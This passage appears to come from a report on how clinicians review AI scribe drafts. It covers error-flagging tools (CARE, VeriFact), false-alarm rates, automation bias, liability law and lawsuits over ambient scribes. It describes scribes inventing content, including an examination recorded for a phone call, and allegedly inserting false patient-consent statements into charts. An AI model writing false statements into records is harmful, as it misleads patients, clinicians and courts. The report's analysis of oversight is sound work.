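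Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. When the fact-by-fact method flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified the same missing fact as the census about three-quarters of the time, based on an automatic comparison of the wording.

The seemingly usable result in the last row of the table would probably be worse on new notes, because the team chose that threshold using the same notes on which it measured the result. The single call's false-alarm rate at the original threshold also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using notes from its own scribe, after someone had checked which of those notes were complete.

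### Choosing how many errors to miss

*CARE*, by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, describes software that flags sentences in an AI summary that the source may not support. It also highlights sentences in the source that seem important and are missing from the summary. A language model rates every sentence five times, and the average gives a score between 0 and 1. The method sets thresholds for those scores, with a statistical guarantee, using documents whose errors are already labelled.

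For hallucinations, the software flags every summary sentence whose support score is *λ* or lower. A higher *λ* means more flags and fewer misses. The hospital chooses *α*, the highest risk it will accept. Suppose it has *n* labelled documents, and that at a given *λ* the software would miss at least one hallucination in *m* of them. CARE uses the smallest *λ* for which

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

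The added 1 in the numerator treats the next document as if it were a miss. With 100 labelled documents and *α* = 0.15, the threshold may miss hallucinations in at most 14 of them. The guarantee is then

P(the next document contains an unflagged hallucination) ≤ *α*

The guarantee assumes that the next document is exchangeable with the labelled ones, roughly meaning it could just as well have been one of them. A hospital that sets the threshold using short clinic notes has no guarantee for long discharge summaries.

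For omissions there are two thresholds. The software highlights a source sentence if its importance score is at least *τ* and its score for being missing is at least *γ*. Let *R*(*τ*, *γ*) be the share of a document's omissions that go unhighlighted, averaged over all documents of that kind. The guarantee is

P(*R*(*τ*, *γ*) ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

With *α* = 0.15 and *δ* = 0.05, the hospital can be 95% confident that the software misses, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions. The software tests pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with those that highlight the most text, and stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test. It then uses the passing pair that highlights the least text. The guarantee assumes that the documents are independent and come from the same population. At these settings, the method needs at least 19 labelled documents.

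In tests on five document collections, average miss rates for both kinds of error stayed at or below the 15% target. But the guarantees have two limits that matter for sign-off.

They are averages, so they don't guarantee a result for any particular patient. In the three collections of long documents, the software failed to highlight at least one omission in 56% to 94% of documents, even though it met the target.

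They also depend on who labelled the errors. In these tests, it was mostly another language model, GPT-5. On 15 doctor–patient conversations, the software missed 3.3% of omissions by GPT-5's labels. By two clinicians' labels, it missed 6.7% and 21.0%, and the second figure is above the 15% limit. A hospital could use its own clinicians' labels instead, but the clinicians would have to agree on what counts as an omission.

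### When most of the source is highlighted

A low miss rate can require a lot of highlighting. For the doctor–patient conversations, CARE highlighted 29% of the source, or about 15 sentences. For the long documents (two collections of hospital records and one of research articles), it highlighted 62% to 72%.

In the longest records, 236 of 359 sentences per hospital stay were highlighted. Clinicians who tested the software took about eight seconds per source sentence, including edits. At that pace, reviewing the highlighted sentences would take about half an hour, and reviewing the full record would take about 48 minutes. Even the 15 sentences from a conversation would take two minutes, twice the time a scribe saves per visit.

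Better thresholds would not help much with the long records. GPT-5 had labelled between 44% and 61% of their sentences as important omissions, so software that highlights 85% of those has to highlight a large part of the text. Some summaries were only a tenth as long as their source, so they had to leave a lot out. A hospital that wants fewer flags may need to define omissions more narrowly, for example as a missing allergy, medicine or test result.

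### What clinicians did with the flags

Three clinicians who co-wrote *CARE* carried out 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without. They marked important source sentences that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. The coverage figures given earlier, 50.4% without flags and 79.0% with them, count omissions that either the clinician marked or the software highlighted. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without flags.

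Clinicians themselves marked only 60.3% of the omissions when they had flags, and the rise from 50.4% could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The published averages make it possible to work out what happened to every 100 omissions in the reviews with flags:

| | Clinician marked it | Clinician did not mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software highlighted it | 38 | 19 | 57 |
| Software did not highlight it | 22 | 21 | 43 |
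| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 19 omissions in the top row account for the whole difference between 60% and 79%. The clinicians may have overlooked them, disagreed that they mattered or seen no need to mark a sentence that was already highlighted. The software did not record whether the clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The edited summaries are a better test, because an omission that a clinician notices but does not fix still reaches the next reader. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of these summaries, and editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The flags showed the clinicians more omissions, but there was no sign that more facts ended up in the summaries. With only three clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

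The clinicians also saw many wrong flags. Reviews averaged 25 highlighted sentences, and GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of them as true omissions. But for sentences that the clinicians had marked themselves, the figure was only 15.2%, so GPT-5's labels may be part of the problem.

### Checking a draft against the chart

A judge that has only the transcript can't detect a penicillin allergy that the patient forgot to mention. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested software that instead compares a text with the patient's earlier records. It splits the text into short statements and retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the chart for each one. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the chart. In one example, an AI summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes,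 the tube was for a procedure.

The team tested the software on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries of 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. For sentences in AI-written summaries, the software's labels matched the clinicians' consensus 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. This does not mean that the software was better than a clinician at finding errors, because a consensus filters out individual slips and is therefore easier to match than a single colleague's labels. The chart also supported most of these sentences, which made agreement easier.

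When at least one clinician had marked a statement as unsupported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. The rate is low partly because this condition selects for disputed statements. But these are the statements a checker most needs to get right, and the clinicians provided no clear standard for them.

Chung and colleagues note that the software can't find omissions and treats everything in the chart as true. It would therefore pass an error that copy-forward had spread through the record. When checking a note from an ambient scribe, it would also find that most of what the patient said that day is not addressed in the chart. It seems most useful for facts that should rarely change. If a draft records no allergies and the chart lists penicillin, the software could alert the clinician before sign-off, although the study did not test that use.

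### Why most flags are false

If serious errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Let *p* be the share of notes with a serious error, *d* the share of those notes that the judge flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the UC Davis pilot, physicians reported a potentially serious error in 5.3% of drafts. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include 53 with such an error and 947 without. Suppose all of these errors are critical omissions. The fact-by-fact method would flag 39.7% of the 53 (21 drafts) and 2.7% of the 947 (26 drafts). So 26 of its 47 flags (55%) would be false, even though 2.7% is the lowest false-alarm rate for either new method. The table repeats the calculation for the other results.

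| Judge and where Fox's team measured its rates | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact by fact, benchmark | 21 | 26 | 55% |
| Single call, benchmark | 31 | 59 | 66% |
| Single call, scribes' notes, stricter threshold | 17 | 49 | 74% |
| Fact by fact, scribes' notes | 27 | 212 | 89% |

Some of the flags counted as false here would point to minor omissions that a clinician might still want to fix. The rates for scribes' notes cover omissions of any severity, so those two rows are rougher than the others. Even so, at *p* = 5.3%, true flags outnumber false ones only if the judge flags faulty notes at least 18 times as often as sound ones. The fact-by-fact method's ratio was about 15 for critical omissions on the benchmark and little more than two on the scribes' notes.

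Checking false flags need not take much time. If a clinician spends two minutes on each flag, as the independent clinician in the census typically did, 47 flags per 1,000 notes add an average of about six seconds per note. At 239 flags, the average is 29 seconds, half the time the scribe saves. The greater risk may be that clinicians who have dismissed eight false flags in a row also dismiss the ninth, which is correct.

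### Relying on the flags

Clinicians could also assume that a note without flags is safe to sign, much as the breast-screening readers described earlier missed more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. They could make the same mistake with an AI judge, which passes most notes that have omissions.

The clinicians in *CARE* show no clear sign of this. Of every 100 omissions, the software failed to highlight 43, and the clinicians marked 22 of those. That is about half, the same share that clinicians found without any flags. They kept searching even though they rated their trust in the flags at 3.8 out of 5. But they had helped to write the paper, their task was to look for omissions, and each made only 25 reviews. A doctor who has seen hundreds of unflagged notes turn out to be fine may search less. *CARE* leaves over-reliance to future studies.

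The flags would do more harm than good if they led clinicians to search so much less that they caught fewer omissions overall. Suppose clinicians catch a third of omissions without help, as in the study of replies to patients, and the judge flags 24.6% of omissions. If clinicians correct every flagged omission, they need to catch only about 12% of the unflagged ones to match their unaided performance. If they act on two thirds of the correct flags, as the *CARE* clinicians' markings suggest, they need to catch about 22% of the unflagged ones.

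So the flags could help, at least with omissions, even if clinicians became somewhat less careful. But less careful clinicians would miss more of the errors that the judge cannot detect, such as a misheard dose that is also wrong in the transcript. A hospital could guard against this by showing the flags only after the clinician has read and corrected the draft. It could also plant a few errors that its judge is known to miss, and compare how many of them clinicians catch with and without the flags.

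## What do the rules count as review, and who answers for a missed error?

The law seldom tells clinicians how to review a draft, so hospitals decide for themselves whether to use source links, planted errors or an AI judge. Most rules require a clinician to sign or review the record but don't define "review". An inspector can check for a signature in seconds, while checking whether the signed text is true takes a recording and several minutes per note. The main American and European rules assign that second check only to the signer.

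### Medicare

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal record-keeping conditions. *42 CFR 482.24* requires every entry to be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. A separate paragraph of the regulation requires records to be accurately written. CMS connected the two requirements in 2009, when its guidance told hospitals to make authors verify that their entries are accurate.

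Under the guidance, a hospital also can't treat an entry as authenticated just because the doctor didn't object within a set time, so a scribe that filed its drafts automatically after two days would not comply. But a signature doesn't show whether the doctor read the draft before clicking "sign."

Hospital inspectors look at a sample of records. CMS tells them to check whether entries are legible and complete, whether the right person signed them, and whether each document was signed only after it was created. A complete record has enough information to identify the patient, support the diagnosis and justify the treatment. A note with an invented examination could pass all these checks, and might look more complete than an accurate one. The inspectors' instructions do not include comparing a note with a recording or asking the patient what happened.

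Claims reviewers check even less. CGS Medicare (2012), in its advice on human scribes, explains that the doctor's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. Reviewers have to look only for that signature and its date. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that CMS updated its advice in July 2025 to cover AI. Clinicians now have to sign records that AI or dictation software transcribed, just as they sign a human scribe's.

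Medicare is stricter about physical signature stamps, accepting them only from clinicians whose disability prevents them from signing by hand. According to Noridian Medicare's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, a clinician who uses the stamp certifies that they have reviewed the document.

Errors that inflate a bill can have heavier consequences if someone discovers them. Under the False Claims Act, a provider who bills the government based on false information is liable if they recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Signing notes without reading them might count as reckless disregard.

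### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with it. They must also tell their patients about the AI.

The duty to review became weaker as the Texas bill progressed. The introduced version made practitioners responsible for the result, as did a later version described in a House analysis. The final version refers practitioners to a professional standard.

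| Version | Uses of AI covered | What the practitioner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Diagnostic or other purposes | Review all the information to ensure that it is accurate for that patient, before entering it in the record |
| In the House | Diagnostic purposes | Check every AI-created record for accuracy and proper data management |
| Enacted | Diagnostic purposes | Review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records |

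There is good reason for the change, because nobody can ensure that every draft is accurate. The first version could have made each missed error a violation, however carefully the doctor had read the draft. The drawback is that a doctor who follows the Board's standards and still signs a draft containing an invented allergy has probably complied.

The narrower scope matters more for ambient scribes, software that turns a conversation into a note. Writing a note does not obviously serve a diagnostic purpose, even if the note contains a diagnosis, so a doctor who uses AI only in this way may have no duty to review under this law. A doctor whose scribe also suggests diagnoses or treatments probably would.

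State agencies must investigate any credible allegation of a violation. Licensing authorities can discipline a practitioner after three violations, and the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation or $25,000 for a deliberate one. Like the False Claims Act, this system depends on someone noticing and reporting a problem. If the signer missed the error, the patient or a later clinician would have to notice and report it.

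### Messages that a clinician has read

California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a disclaimer about the AI and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill.

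The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft, and a message that a doctor has checked and adopted is arguably the doctor's own. But the law does not define reading or reviewing, or require clinics to keep evidence of either.

A review that misses an error can leave the patient worse informed than no review. For each error in the simulation's four flawed replies, most physicians sent the reply with the error still in it. Had the patients been real and in California, those replies would have needed no disclaimer, because a physician had reviewed them. A patient who received the same text straight from the software would at least have had the disclaimer as a warning.

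Patients can't easily enforce the law either. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) notes that the state's medical boards expected to create a complaint process but had not set a date. Even with one, a patient who receives an unlabelled message can't tell whether a doctor wrote it, a doctor read it or the clinic broke the law.

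### Police reports and the first draft

California requires more of police officers. Software now drafts their reports from body-worn camera audio, much as a scribe drafts a clinical note from a consultation. The state responded with Senate Bill 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*, which took effect in January 2026. Each police agency must have a policy that requires an AI-assisted report to name the software and disclose that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must also sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.

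An officer can sign that statement without reading, just as a doctor can. The larger difference from medicine is that the agency has to keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the software worked from. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the bill partly because a kept draft would help defence lawyers, judges and supervisors see which parts the AI wrote. Without the draft, EFF argued, it is hard to tell whether an officer is lying about which parts those were.

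A kept draft also makes it possible to measure review, using the same *e* and *c* as for clinical notes.

| What an outsider has | What they can measure |
|---|---|
| The signed report | Nothing about the review |
| The signed report and the first draft | The edit rate, and the share of reports that officers signed unchanged |
| Both texts and the footage | Which drafts were wrong (*e*), what share of those the officers corrected (*c*), and which errors the officers added |

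Suppose an auditor compares 200 signed reports and their drafts with the footage. The auditor finds an error in 50 of the drafts, and 35 of those errors remain in the signed reports. The officers corrected 15 of the 50 faulty drafts, so *c* is 30%. Without the drafts, the auditor could still find the 35 errors but would not know how many others the officers had corrected.

The law does not guarantee such an audit. It has no penalties of its own and does not assign anyone to make the comparison. The audit trail has to identify the footage, but this section does not require the agency to keep the footage as long as the report, or to log how long the officer spent reading. The bill as introduced in the California Legislature would have made agencies keep every draft, which would have shown more of how a report changed.

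The police rule is still more useful than most medical ones, for two reasons. A defence lawyer has a strong motive to look for errors, whereas a patient may never open the note. Also, under the law, a draft is not the officer's statement, so the officer can correct it without appearing to change their story.

In medicine, privacy is often a reason to delete recordings. British Columbia's privacy regulator, the OIPC, tells organisations in *AI scribes and BC privacy law* to delete voice recordings after transcription. Even while a recording exists, the patient may be unable to get it. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports a 2026 ruling by a judge in Washington state, who treated exam-room audio as administrative material similar to handwritten notes. According to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*, the patient, Gail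 Renee Raphael, wanted the recording of a telehealth visit with her primary care doctor. The ruling does not bind courts in other states, but it gives clinics an argument for refusing similar requests.

A clinic could keep the first draft and delete the audio. The draft is a short text, and most of its content is in the signed note anyway. Comparing the two would show how often clinicians sign drafts unchanged, but it would not show *c*.

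### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

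These articles therefore place duties on the supplier and the hospital, whereas the Texas law places the duty to review on the practitioner. Whether the articles would improve review is less certain. Awareness of automation bias may not protect reviewers much, since flawed advice still misled physicians who had trained in using AI. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its most concrete check applies to identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

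Most ambient scribes probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public health services, but not writing clinical notes. A scribe can also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment under EU device law. Software that only transcribes a conversation has a good case for being exempt. A scribe that recommends a diagnosis or treatment would probably need the assessment. Scribes that summarise are harder to classify, because leaving out a symptom can affect treatment as much as suggesting a drug.

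The original timetable applied the high-risk duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to a scribe that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

The Act also leaves open who is responsible when oversight fails. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) raises this question about software that classifies bone marrow cells. The candidates are the clinician who accepted the output without enough scrutiny, the developer whose model was overconfident, and the institution that deployed it without adequate safeguards.

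The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a separate law, settles part of that question. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the software was defective and caused the harm. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that someone else, such as the clinician, also contributed to the harm.

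### What health regulators tell clinicians

Professional regulators mostly hold the clinician responsible. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), which licenses the province's doctors, states in *Is your clinic ready for AI?* that tools such as ambient scribes do not change a doctor's professional responsibilities, including the duty to provide safe, high-quality care.

Australia's national commission on health care safety warned in its 2025 guidance that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they accept an AI scribe's output as accurate and complete (quoted in Bala, 2026, *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*). The guidance still holds the clinician responsible for the quality and accuracy of that output.

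The OIPC, British Columbia's privacy regulator, requires human review before anyone uses AI-generated content in care, but it holds organisations responsible for the accuracy of what enters the record. It may do so because it regulates privacy rather than medical practice. A clinic in the province therefore can't assume that a doctor's signature ends the clinic's own responsibility for a wrong entry.

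### Should the signer be liable?

Those who would hold the signer liable can draw on a standard idea in the economics of law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply, because that prevents the most harm for the least effort. The signing clinician seems to fit, because they were at the visit and can delete a wrong instruction in seconds. A supplier has no way of knowing that the doctor never intended to prescribe aspirin.

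Bala, an analyst who writes for a medical billing company, distinguishes a proofreader, who checks the wording, from a physician, who checks whether what it says is true. On this view, review is medical work, and the reviewer should answer for it as for any other medical decision. This accountability also gives the patient a named person to hold responsible.

Critics reply that a person can be present and still have little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

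Clinicians who use ambient scribes have some of the same problems. They often don't choose the product, the length of the appointment or how long the clinic keeps the recording. Suppliers may not know how well clinicians can review drafts with their software. Biro, Pines and colleagues report in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026) that few suppliers provide systematic evidence of how clinicians using their interfaces detect errors. The large record systems also restrict what a scribe can display. Hospitals could run their own tests, but Biro and colleagues think most American providers may lack the means. One author works for Suki, which sells a scribe, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

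In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that such policies encourage agencies to adopt flawed software by suggesting that a human will catch its mistakes. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they use an algorithm. Green studied government decisions, such as those in criminal justice, rather than clinical notes. If a hospital followed his proposal, it would have to estimate *c* before relying on sign-off to make a scribe safe.

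Defenders of clinician liability can fairly object to the comparison with Elish's accidents. The pilots of flight 447 had a few minutes to work out what was happening, while a doctor can usually leave a draft unsigned for an hour, or delete it and write the note from scratch. Malpractice law also requires reasonable care, not perfection. A doctor who read the note properly and missed a believable wrong number may not have been negligent, but it is hard to call one who signed a thousand words after five seconds a victim of the software. Signers would also have less reason to read the notes if they never had to answer for errors.

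The critics' best reply is that the easiest way to prevent an error depends on the error. For example, one scribe recorded a physical examination in its note of a telephone call. Its supplier could prevent this error by leaving the examination section blank in remote consultations. If clinicians instead spent five seconds checking each note for it, the 2.5 million consultations that one health system recorded in 14 months would have taken them about 3,500 hours to check, and they would still have missed some of the errors.

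| Error in the signed note | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction that contradicts the doctor's plan | The clinician | They know what they decided |
| An examination recorded during a telephone call | The supplier | One change to the software protects every user |
| A misheard dose that no one can check because the clinic has deleted the audio | The clinic | It decides how long to keep recordings |
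| A mistake that the doctor missed because the schedule left no time to read | The clinic | It sets the schedule |

Calabresi's principle therefore supports dividing responsibility, although it is often used to argue for holding the signer liable. Fear of a lawsuit can make a clinician read a note they would have skipped, but it cannot restore a deleted recording. That fear may also encourage the defensive edits that clinicians at Irvine described, which protect the doctor more than the patient.

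Under American law, employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so a hospital may pay for an employed doctor's missed error, although a licensing board would still discipline the doctor. No court seems to have published a judgment on how the clinician, hospital and supplier should share the cost of an error in an AI-drafted note.

### The case against Sharp HealthCare

One early lawsuit over an ambient scribe concerns a sentence that the patient believes is false. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in a California state court in late November 2025. He alleges that a clinic used Abridge's scribe to record his appointment without his consent. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025)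 sets out the complaint's main claims.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Sharp was introducing Abridge's scribe in April 2025 | The complaint, and Abridge's own announcement |
| The clinic recorded Saucedo's visit in July without telling him | The complaint |
| Abridge inserted statements into charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened | The complaint |
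| Sharp apologised and acknowledged the recording when Saucedo contacted it | The complaint |
| Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients | The complaint's estimate |

Only the introduction of the scribe has support outside the complaint. Abridge (2025) announced it on April 10 and promised "comprehensive, compliant, and billable documentation". The complaint's other claims are allegations, and the press reports mention no ruling on whether they are true. Sharp told ArcaMax that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities but that it could not comment on pending litigation.

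If the consent statement was false, it should have been among the easiest errors to catch, because the clinician only had to remember whether they had asked for consent. But people tend to skim wording that appears in every note, as the doctors in Berdahl's study may have done when they signed blanket statements that all other systems were negative. The software also allegedly inserted the wording automatically. If so, Sharp or Abridge could fix the fault for all patients at once, although each clinician could also have made the statement true by asking.

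The recording might not settle what happened. In the workflow that Duggan and colleagues describe, the clinician asks for consent before pressing the record button, so the audio would contain neither the question nor the answer. If the software then wrote "consented", nothing in the audio would support it, even if the patient had agreed. The audio may also no longer exist. According to the complaint, Sharp told Saucedo that it could stay on the supplier's servers for about a month. The court may have to weigh a patient's memory against a medical record, which courts usually trust.

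Saucedo wants damages, a court order against using the scribe without proper consent, and corrections to patients' records. The corrections could be difficult because, for each of perhaps 100,000 charts, someone would have to find out whether the patient had agreed, and the disputed sentence would be useless as evidence. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* lists safeguards that, according to the complaint, Sharp should have used, including notices before the visit, a signal that recording is under way and written authorisation. Sharp would have had to introduce most of these itself, since a clinician could ask for verbal consent but could not add a recording signal to the app.

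Later suits also focus on recording rather than clinical errors. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), three patients accuse health systems of recording medical conversations and transmitting them without meaningful consent. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports that the two defendants, too, used Abridge. O'Brien's *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (2026) describes a similar claim under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* covers a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital over the supplier's alleged use of recordings to improve its products.

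Damages probably explain part of this pattern. California's law on secret recording allows $5,000 per violation without proof of injury, so a class of 100,000 patients could in theory claim $500 million. A patient harmed by a wrong dose in a signed note has to prove negligence and causation, usually in an individual lawsuit. The shortage of such lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that missed errors are harmless.
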